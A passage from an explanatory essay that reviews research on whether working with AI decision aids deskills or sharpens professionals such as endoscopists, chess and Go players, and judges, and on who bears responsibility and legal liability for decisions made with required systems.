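The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 16 points to 6. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in that experiment.

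Liu and colleagues emphasize persistence, the willingness to keep trying. But even if participants would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest may come from practice, because the group without AI had just worked through the earlier problems on their own and seen the correct answer after each mistake. The experiments therefore combine reduced effort with missed learning and provide little evidence of deskilling.

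How people used the chatbot seemed to affect their later performance. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints and 89% for those who had not used it. But people chose how to use it, and those who did not use it may have been more motivated from the start.

A doctor has much stronger reasons to persist than an online worker whose pay did not depend on their answers. Participants were also free to ignore the chatbot, so the experiments did not test compulsory use. The experiments are most relevant to the first hours after a system fails, when a professional has to work without it and the work feels unusually slow.

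### Trainees who never acquire the skill

The Polish endoscopists had decades of unaided experience, which a doctor who starts training now may never get. A profession's average unaided skill can also fall without any individual getting worse. Suppose that doctors who trained without AI find 70 of 100 adenomas unaided, those who trained with it find 55, and each year a twentieth of the workforce retires and is replaced by doctors who trained with AI. After ten years half the doctors are new, and the average has fallen to 62.5.

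Jason Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, asked in an interview whether AI would train endoscopists "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps." Levartovsky and Kopylov similarly fear that trainees will not develop the search patterns of the best examiners, citing an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes traveled less across the screen when AI was on. They recommend regular sessions without AI for trainees and separate tests of competence.

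The Norwegian study included seven less experienced endoscopists, who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. They found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the final rate was almost the same as the first, so the endoscopists apparently gained no lasting skill from using the AI.

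An average of about 17 months passed between the trainees' first and last sets of examinations, so one might have expected them to improve anyway. AI may have held them back, or they may have already reached their plateau, since earlier research found that trainees' detection stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because it had no group that trained for the same period without AI. Three of the seven trainees also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

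*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment outside medicine in which 52 mostly junior software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half with an AI assistant and half without. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% and the others 67%. This is direct evidence of failure to learn, though only over a single session. Medical trainees also have supervisors and years in which to catch up.

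Career stage may also affect who relies on a system. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used a polyp detector. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career endoscopists had stopped using the detector because they found the alerts distracting and of little benefit. The pattern is tentative with so few interviews, but it suggests that when use is optional, many of the doctors with the most skill to lose may opt out. A rule that everyone must use the system would keep them exposed to it, and would also prevent trainees from choosing to practice without it.

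### No direct tests on judges or police

No published study appears to test whether judges or police officers decide worse without a system after working with one. The court studies show how scores and recommendations change decisions while judges have them. In Kentucky, judges drifted back toward their old habits, which suggests that they had not come to depend on the score but does not show how accurate they were.

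One obstacle to measuring deskilling in judges is the selective labels problem. A bail file does not show how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so it lacks the answer key that a recording with known polyps provides. Randomized trials of the PSA could partly overcome this problem. These trials randomly assign risk reports to cases, so researchers could compare judges' early and late decisions in the cases without one. If those decisions became less accurate over time, while those of judges elsewhere who never received reports did not, deskilling would be a plausible explanation.

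In a simpler test, Spanish police officers could record their own estimate of a woman's risk before VioGén displays its score, and researchers could track how well those estimates predict further violence as officers gain experience with the system. The researchers would again have to account for the protection each woman received. They would also need to analyze new officers separately, because most have never assessed such a case without the software.

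## Sharpening: when working with AI improves unaided judgment

Working with an AI system can also sharpen people's skills, so that they do better without the system than they did before they had it. An endoscopist who finds more adenomas only while her AI detector is running is not an example of this.

People usually improve with practice, so even a gain that remains when the system is off may have nothing to do with the system. To show that AI sharpened anyone's judgment, a study needs a comparison with people who practiced without it. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) had 132 adults solve logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes during which some could use AI help, then alone again. The median unaided score rose from 1.89 to 3.35 correctly placed objects per minute. But the 42 participants who never had AI did about as well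 at the end as those who had received the more informative kind of help.

### A chess course with a help button

*Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, reports the longest experiment on this question, which lasted 12 weeks. According to Glessmer, in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the participants were 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. They were paid $10 and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

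*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the platform, describes how it worked. Students played against a chess program set to their own level. At critical positions, the app alerted them that there was an optimal move but did not show it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed the choice or showed the better move and explained why it mattered. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed and explained the best move before they played.

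Students without the button improved by 64% and students with it by 30%. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that the difference was still there weeks after the training ended.

Students with the button did better in the training games, but the others eventually caught up. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, written by one of the researchers, reports that requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, or one every three or four moves. Students knew how this was affecting them, and one said in an interview, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of the students with the button chose to have no tips.

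Strong players overused the button as much as beginners did. The button did less harm to students who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but they still learned less than similar students without it. Most of the harm came from requests about positions that were difficult but within the student's ability. Asking about trivial or hopeless positions made little difference, presumably because students had little to learn from working on those alone.

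Both groups also learned more than club members who had not joined the study. This is weaker evidence for sharpening, because the experiment did not randomly assign anyone to train without AI, and the members who stayed out may have been less keen or played less.

### Choice, amount and kind of help

In the chess study, students who could choose when to get help learned less than students who had no choice, even though they wanted to improve and understood the risk. This result counts against the assumption that optional help is safer than imposed help because people can decline what they don't need.

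However, choice was not the only thing that differed. The button also gave students more help, and help of a stronger kind.

| | Alerts only | Alerts and button |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | An alert at critical positions | The same alert, and the best move on request |
| After the move | Confirmation or correction | The same |
| Who controls the help | The platform | The platform and the student |
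| Improvement | 64% | 30% |

The experiment therefore shows that adding this button did harm, but not how much of the harm came from having a choice. A third group could settle this if the platform showed its members just as many best moves, at times they did not choose. If they also improved by about 30%, the harm would come from seeing the answers, regardless of who decided when to show them.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, possibly because it made playing less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to

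64% × 0.76 = 49%

That would explain 15 points of the 34-point gap between the groups. The real share is probably smaller, since extra practice usually brings diminishing returns. Most of the gap must then come from what students did during their games.

The experiment does not support compulsory AI advice in general. The better arrangement gave students a hint whether or not they wanted one, but withheld the answer until they had moved. A rule that a doctor or judge must see the system's recommendation before deciding supplies the answer in every case. This makes it more like the button than the alerts, except that the professional cannot choose whether to use it.

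### A signal to think and a signal to move

Another chess experiment compared the two kinds of help. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes about 300 players, including 36 with official master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, the AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it indicated only that the moment was important (an attention signal), and in the rest it gave no help.

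Action signals and attention signals both led to better results than playing without AI. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. A player who follows a recommended move may reach a position without knowing the plan that made the move good, and then has to continue alone. Attention signals made players slow down and think, and those players also played better afterwards.

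Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, which showed them a good move, from attention signals, which only told them that one existed. Novices got less, because knowing that a good move exists doesn't help much if you can't find it. A hospital might therefore give specialists alerts and junior doctors more explicit advice, but junior doctors also have the greatest need to learn to make these judgments themselves.

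The experiment measured play within the same games, so it shows how advice affects the next few decisions, not whether skill improves over months. It is most relevant to work in which one decision leads to another. A doctor who starts a treatment because a system recommended it must later decide what to do about side effects, whereas a judge who sets bail usually has no further decision to make about it. The researchers make an exception for collision warnings in aircraft, where the pilot has no time to consider alternatives.

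### Help on request that did not hurt

Optional help has worked better in other settings. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. All took the test without help.

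Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text, about 9% more. Those who had to wait for it scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that waiting would help. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), but it does not support the idea that a period of unaided work always improves learning.

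Students who had to wait for the tutor tended to send many long questions as soon as it appeared, while the others used it gradually as they read. Those who waited also had 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, so the delay reduced the amount of help as well as changing its timing. Students took the test immediately after studying, so it didn't measure what they remembered weeks later.

The chess button spares a student from finding the move, which is the skill she is trying to learn, whereas a student who asks the economics tutor about a paragraph still has to understand and remember the answer. Research on school mathematics is consistent with this difference. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied students who practiced with GPT-4. As Fischer and colleagues summarize the results, students with the ordinary version did worse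 on a later exam without AI, but this harm disappeared when the instructions to GPT-4 prevented it from simply giving answers. The students with the safer version only drew level with those who had practiced without AI, so the safer version removed the harm but did not sharpen their unaided performance.

Help gets a learner past an obstacle, but withholding it may teach her more. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) explains that educational researchers call this the assistance dilemma. One response is to make help slightly harder to get. Hamsa Bastani suggests a 30-second delay before each hint or a limit on the number of requests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), another experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. But people who struggle are also more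 likely to ask, so part of that difference may have existed before they used the AI.

Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by matching people with similar starting scores. People who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 of six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for matched people who never asked. People who asked for help less often averaged 4.95, compared with 4.61 for their matches, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Matching on starting scores cannot remove differences in motivation, so the result only suggests that occasional help is harmless.

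### Go after AlphaGo

The best evidence that professionals can learn from AI comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The following year Leela, a program stronger than any human, became freely available, and professionals began to study with it. They are barred from using such programs in official matches, so their play in those matches shows their unaided skill, as long as they obey the rule.

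Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analyzed 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. For each move, they used a Go program to calculate

loss = chance of winning after the best move − chance of winning after the move played

Before Leela's release, the average move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. After the release, that loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players made fewer serious errors (defined as moves that cut the chance of winning by at least 10 points), and their worst mistakes became smaller. They also chose the program's preferred move more often, which suggests that they improved at least partly by learning from AI.

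Younger players improved more than older ones, and less skilled professionals improved more than the best. The improvement was largest early in the game, where memory could help because openings recur. Memorizing the AI's openings helps a player, but a doctor or judge seldom sees exactly the same case twice. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 and links the improvement to players trying new moves. They were therefore unlikely to be only repeating old patterns more accurately, though they may have copied some of the new moves from the AI.

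Professional Go players could study AlphaGo's moves from 2016, but watching AI play was apparently not enough. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) found that players began to decide like an AI only after they could observe its reasoning. In 1.3 million moves, decisions improved only among players with access to programs that showed their reasoning.

A Go program shows its reasoning by displaying how likely each possible move is to win and how play might continue, not by giving a written explanation. Shin and colleagues' result may also have a simpler cause. A player with her own copy of the program can check every move she has made and get thousands of corrections, whereas AlphaGo's published games gave her none. Either way, the players who improved had much more than a list of recommended moves.

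Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) went further in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* and tried to teach ideas that humans did not yet have. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play, for patterns absent from human games. They kept only those that another AI could learn from examples. Then they showed positions illustrating each pattern to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one position, most players would attack the enemy king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

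After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters found more of its moves in other positions built on the same patterns. The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it shows that such teaching is possible but not how well it works. It also shows that people can learn from well-chosen examples even if nobody can explain the idea neatly.

### When the customer-service assistant went down

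Professional Go players study with AI between matches, but most other professionals would have to learn from it while they work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found signs of learning on the job in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents. During chats with customers, an AI assistant suggested replies that the agents could edit or ignore. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average, and by more among newer and less skilled agents.

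During the assistant's occasional outages, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was larger for agents who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

In the chess experiment, by contrast, the students who relied most on the AI learned the least. The results probably differ because customers have the same problems again and again, while chess positions rarely repeat. An agent who has sent a good reply 20 times may remember it, but remembering the answer to one chess position is little help with the next. Much professional work includes both kinds of task. A junior doctor could learn the standard dose of a drug by repeatedly seeing it recommended, without learning to recognize patients for whom it is wrong.

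The outages are still limited evidence. They were short, so they don't show whether the improvement would have lasted. The company also did not randomly decide which agents followed the assistant most closely, so those who did may have been more eager to learn.

### Explanations that answer a likely mistake

AI explanations usually give reasons for the system's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn more from a contrastive explanation, which also gives reasons why the answer they would probably have chosen is worse.

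Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates. A conventional explanation listed everything in favor of pilates, including its intensity and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility.

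One model recommended an exercise, and another, trained on ordinary people's choices, predicted which exercise a person would likely choose. The system then compared the two exercises on each criterion and kept only the differences, which a language model turned into sentences.

The experiment included 628 online participants. Each did five cases alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right in 10 of the 14.

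| Help during the 14 cases | Correct in the final unaided test |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Conventional explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

The figures are adjusted for how well people did at the start. The 8-point advantage of the predicted contrast over the conventional explanation was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question on a five-case test. Asking people to answer first did not teach them significantly more than predicting their answer, and it left them feeling less competent and less free to choose.

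The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable, because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who performed close to chance from the groups with AI but not from the group without it. This probably made the AI groups look better. It matters less for the comparison between two kinds of explanation, since the same rule applied to both.

Better learning did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. They followed the AI's wrong recommendations 58% of the time, whether they saw the conventional explanation or the predicted contrast. People's sense of their own competence also did not track how much they had learned. A hospital would therefore have to test its doctors to find out whether a system is sharpening their judgment, because asking them could be misleading. Buçinca and colleagues tested only members of the public, in a single session, so lasting effects on experts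 remain unknown.

### Conditions for learning from AI

These cases suggest that working with AI improves unaided judgment when people attempt the problem before they see the answer, learn quickly and reliably whether they were right, and get something from the system that they can apply to other problems. No successful case clearly depended on attempting the problem first alone, and two succeeded without it.

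| Case | Attempt before the answer | Prompt and reliable feedback | Something to apply elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess with alerts only | Yes | Yes | Explanations of missed moves |
| Professional Go | Yes, in matches | Yes, from later analysis | Likely continuations and chances of winning |
| Customer service | No | Partly, from customers' replies | Wording for recurring problems |
| Predicted contrast | No | No, only the AI's advice, which was sometimes wrong | Differences between two options |

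The third condition is the only one that all four cases meet. Attempting a problem first may help mainly because it makes people think about the problem, and a good contrast can do that too. But in a chess game, a player who sees the best move has little reason to think, so it matters more whether the attempt comes first.

Feedback needs to be reliable because people can learn a system's mistakes along with its strengths. This matters little in Go, where the program is far better than any professional, but it matters a great deal when the professional's job is to catch the system's errors. Suppose an AI misses 10 of 100 cancers and a radiologist misses 20, independently of the AI. About two cancers then get past both. After studying the AI's decisions, she misses only 15, but the AI also misses 6 of those because she has learned some of its mistakes. Her unaided judgment has improved, yet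 three times as many cancers now get past the pair. Training on confirmed diagnoses would avoid much of this problem, because she would learn from the patients' results instead of the AI's decisions.

### Which professions can meet the conditions

Pilots can meet all three in a simulator. The crew deals with a fault, sees the effect within seconds and can replay the flight with an instructor. Pilots can also learn to understand an autopilot that follows known rules. An ordinary flight offers much less, because the autopilot usually acts before the pilot attempts anything.

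An endoscopist gets reliable feedback on the tissue she removes but none on the polyps she overlooks. A detector could tell her about some of those, but it puts a frame around the spot while she is still searching. Finding the spot is much of the skill she needs to practice, so the frame is closer to revealing a chess move than to alerting a player to a position. The colonoscopy studies show little sign that this kind of exposure improves anyone's unaided detection. In Norway, for instance, the less experienced doctors' adjusted results were almost the same after exposure to AI as before.

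A clinic could instead let doctors search recorded examinations on their own and then show them what they missed. Using recordings also avoids the risk of harming a patient by withholding useful help so that her doctor will learn, a risk that doesn't arise when a chess student loses a practice game. Radiologists can also train on recorded cases, using old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known, without waiting two years for an interval cancer to appear.

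Bail judges do not get reliable feedback, however many cases they decide. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 10 of them offend. Of the 40 she detains, 30 would have behaved well. She has made 40 mistakes but can discover only the 10 releases that went wrong, and each of those is a reason to be stricter. She could become more severe with experience and believe that her judgment had improved.

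The Public Safety Assessment meets the condition about learnable reasons unusually well, since it has only nine inputs and a fixed formula. A judge could learn to estimate the score herself, but this would improve her judgment only if the score is more accurate than she was. Courts could also train judges by testing them on old cases in which the defendant was released and the outcome is known. Judges would get quick feedback, but only about the kinds of people whom earlier judges were willing to release.

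Patrol officers face a similar difficulty with predicted crime locations. Suppose a square has a 5% chance of a burglary during a shift, ten times the chance elsewhere. An officer who patrols it will see no burglary on about 19 shifts out of 20, even if his presence deters nobody. He would need records from hundreds of shifts to tell this forecast from a useless one, and some of those records would have to come from squares the department had deliberately left unpatrolled.

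## Accountability: who answers for a decision made with a required system

A patrol officer who cannot tell useful crime forecasts from useless ones may still have to answer for acting on them. "Answering for" a decision can mean several things, and requiring a system does not affect them all in the same way.

### Five kinds of responsibility

At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew helped cause the collision by descending as TCAS commanded. They had little control over the collision, in the sense of being able to bring about a different result, because they did not know in time that the other aircraft was also descending.

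A judge has to explain a sentence, and a higher court can reverse it if the reasons are inadequate. But in the United States, the defendant generally cannot sue her for damages over it. She has a duty to explain the sentence but no legal liability for it, meaning no obligation to pay compensation or undergo punishment. Liability can also exist without control. A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of a doctor it employs, even if no manager knew about the patient. Blame is other people's judgment, and it can fall on someone who had no control and broke no law.

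Accountability means having to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Arguments about AI are often mistaken because people assume that when a law makes someone accountable, it also gives them control.

### Knowledge and the freedom to decide otherwise

According to *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if her actions contributed to it and she understood the situation well enough. Many also require that she was free to act otherwise. If these conditions are right, an employer that forces a professional to follow a system she cannot understand removes her moral responsibility for the result, whatever the terms of her contract.

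In one objection, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) imagined a man who acts for his own reasons, though someone else would have forced him to act if he had hesitated. The man seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Similarly, a judge who must follow a harsh recommendation has a poor excuse if she wanted the harsh sentence anyway. The requirement excuses her only if it explains what she did. The other objection is that ignorance can be a person's own fault. A doctor who never opened the chart cannot defend herself by saying she did not know what was in it.

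With those qualifications, the argument gives different results at each level of obligation.

| Level of obligation | Effect on the freedom to decide otherwise | What the professional can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| On request | None | The decision, including whether to ask |
| Shown by default | Little, though the advice may anchor her judgment | The decision |
| Must consult | Little, if she has enough time | The decision and a proper look at the advice |
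| Must answer with reasons | Disagreement takes effort and goes on record | The decision and her reasons |
| Must follow unless a superior agrees | She can only propose a departure | Raising the problem, while the superior answers for a refusal |
| Must follow | None remains, apart from stated exceptions | Carrying out the advice and recognizing exceptions |

How strongly a professional is obliged to use a system does not determine how much she knows. A compulsory score with visible inputs leaves a judge better informed than an optional score with a secret formula. But requiring the system can reduce a professional's knowledge over time if it erodes her skills, and her employer then shares the blame for what she no longer notices. Her freedom also depends on whether she has time to disagree with the system.

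### Six options, or one

Faas and colleagues tested how losing options affects people's sense of responsibility. Their 274 participants each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and an alarm signaled the participant to take over. Six actions then appeared. Depending on their group, participants could choose from all six, or from only four, two or one because an AI had grayed out the rest as unsafe. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the first nine videos, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced one.

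Participants with one selectable action made better and faster decisions in the first nine videos. Having two or four options instead of six brought no significant improvement. Participants with one option also felt less responsible for the final crash, while the other three groups felt about equally responsible. Those with one option felt that they had understood less and contributed less to the crash. Although they felt less responsible themselves, they did not hold the system's developer significantly more responsible than the other groups did.

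Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. Organizations employ human overseers partly so that someone is responsible if a system fails. Restricting the overseer's choices made the drone safer only when it left her no meaningful choice, and then she no longer felt responsible.

People can feel responsible for an outcome without being responsible for it. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the tenth video, yet participants with six useless options felt more responsible than those with one, probably because they assumed that another choice would have worked. An employer could therefore make its staff feel responsible by giving them options that change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices." Their participants were members of the public with no real drone to lose, and professionals who know a system well might be harder to mislead.

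### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure over which she had limited control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by letting blame fall on the nearest person.

Besides Air France 447, her examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor because they thought it was getting too much water. The control room did not display the cooling water level directly, so they inferred it from a tank whose readings were misleading. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident. Early headlines nevertheless attributed the accident mainly to human error.

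Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the machine's operators had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public and they visibly did something wrong.

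Elish also applies her idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The software failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking, which did not work while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

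The case ended after Elish wrote. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 final report that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided or softened the impact if she had been watching the road. It also criticized Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one several months before the crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, which settled with the victim's family. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

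Elish's concept fits this case only in part, because the driver deserved some of the blame. She could have looked up and braked, and she neglected her only task. But Uber had made her lapse more likely by leaving one person to watch a car that seldom needed her, and more dangerous by switching off the Volvo's automatic braking. Only she was convicted of a crime. The case is better described as blame out of proportion to control than as the scapegoating of an innocent person.

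### When a recommendation shelters the decider

A system can also protect the person who uses it from blame. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges who decided on pretrial release in four large American courts. Several dreaded seeing news reports that a defendant they had released had hurt someone. One, whom he calls Judge Hall, said of the risk score that "sometimes we'll use it as a justification" when it supported release but a victim wanted the defendant locked up.

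Judges in these courts cited the score when it helped them politically. When it didn't, they said they were ruling "despite" the score and briefly gave their own reason. They reported no comparable scrutiny for detaining someone with a low score. This is consistent with Albright's finding that a lenient bail recommendation changed decisions even when it gave judges no new information.

Esthappan interviewed fewer than half of the 61 judges who handled such hearings in these courts, and the interviews cannot show how often judges use a score as cover. Using a score this way is not always harmful. Judge Hall may have been doing what the law required, and the score made it easier to resist pressure. It becomes dangerous when the score is wrong, because the judge can blame the tool, the developer can say the judge was free to disagree, and nobody accepts responsibility to the defendant for the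 mistake.

### What jurors think of doctors who reject AI advice

Ordinary malpractice law applies to doctors who use AI. As Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a patient in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. Whether the doctor breached that duty depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the United States, a jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, the opinion of a court-appointed expert is often decisive.

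A hospital rule that requires doctors to use a system does not replace the legal standard of care, so obeying the rule is not a complete defense. The hospital may be liable for its employee's negligence or for its own, for example if it bought a system it should have known was unsafe. The manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, which leaves claims for a doctor's negligence mostly to national law.

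In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked American adults to judge such a case as jurors. A doctor was treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the doctor gave.

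| Treatment given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, 2020 survey | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard dose, 2020 survey | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| Standard dose, 2023 survey | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, 2023 survey | 5.16 | 4.74 |

When the treatment and harm were the same, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. Participants therefore gave the AI's opinion more weight than standard practice, but its effect was about a third as large in the later survey. The two surveys recruited people differently, so attitudes may not have changed that much.

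Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint. The physicians rated a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. None of these surveys had a version without AI, so they do not show whether introducing a system makes doctors more or less likely to lose a lawsuit.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), 1,334 American participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants considered the radiologist more culpable if AI had detected the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein warned that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing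 it without AI.

According to a summary of the study by AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed if the AI had flagged it, and 50.0% did if the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. When participants learned that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed the AI had flagged fell to 48.8%. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports that people judged the radiologist less harshly when given error rates.

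A radiologist who has received an alert has more information, so it is reasonable to expect more of her. But if half the alerts are false, she will often be right to reject one. A juror who doesn't know the error rate will probably consider only the alert she should have followed.

In a 2026 follow-up, the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. The second review did not help the patient, so jurors were apparently giving the radiologist credit for care. AJMC (2026) notes that such a study cannot predict real trial results. Real jurors hear experts and discuss the case with one another, and many claims settle before they reach a jury. AJMC also notes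 that nobody knows whether a second review would help a radiologist when the AI misses something.

### How blame can make optional advice compulsory

These experiments suggest that a doctor gets more blame for rejecting advice that was right than for following advice that was wrong. The table exaggerates this difference and uses invented units of blame. The doctor is formally free to override the advice.

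| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | 0 | 2 |
| Doctor overrides it | 10 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, overriding it exposes her to less blame only if

10 × (1 − *p*) < 2 × *p*

Overriding the system exposes the doctor to less expected blame than following it only when *p*, the probability she gives to the advice being wrong, is above 83%. If she is 70% sure that the advice is wrong, she can expect 1.4 units of blame for following it and 3 for overriding it, so she protects herself by following advice that she thinks will probably harm the patient. If the two mistakes are equally bad for patients, she should override whenever *p* is above 50%. If nobody ever blamed doctors for following the system, overriding would never be safer for them, however much they doubted the advice, and anyone who wanted to avoid blame would have to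 follow it even though it was formally optional.

Most doctors also care about their patients, which weakens this pressure. In bail decisions, the pressure depends on what the tool recommends. Judges get blamed mainly for releasing people, so a recommendation to detain can be close to binding, while a recommendation to release can be easy to ignore.

An organization could correct the asymmetry by blaming people more for following wrong advice or less for overriding right advice. Either change can bring the threshold back to 50%, but the first leaves a doctor facing heavy blame whatever she does. Reducing the blame for a careful override seems better, because it does not give her another reason to avoid difficult cases.

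### Loomis and the written warning

Courts can also try to keep judges responsible by regulating the reasons they give. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is a leading example. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and he scored high on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

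Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not check the scores because the developer kept its formula secret, that the scores described a group rather than him, and that the tool improperly took his sex into account.

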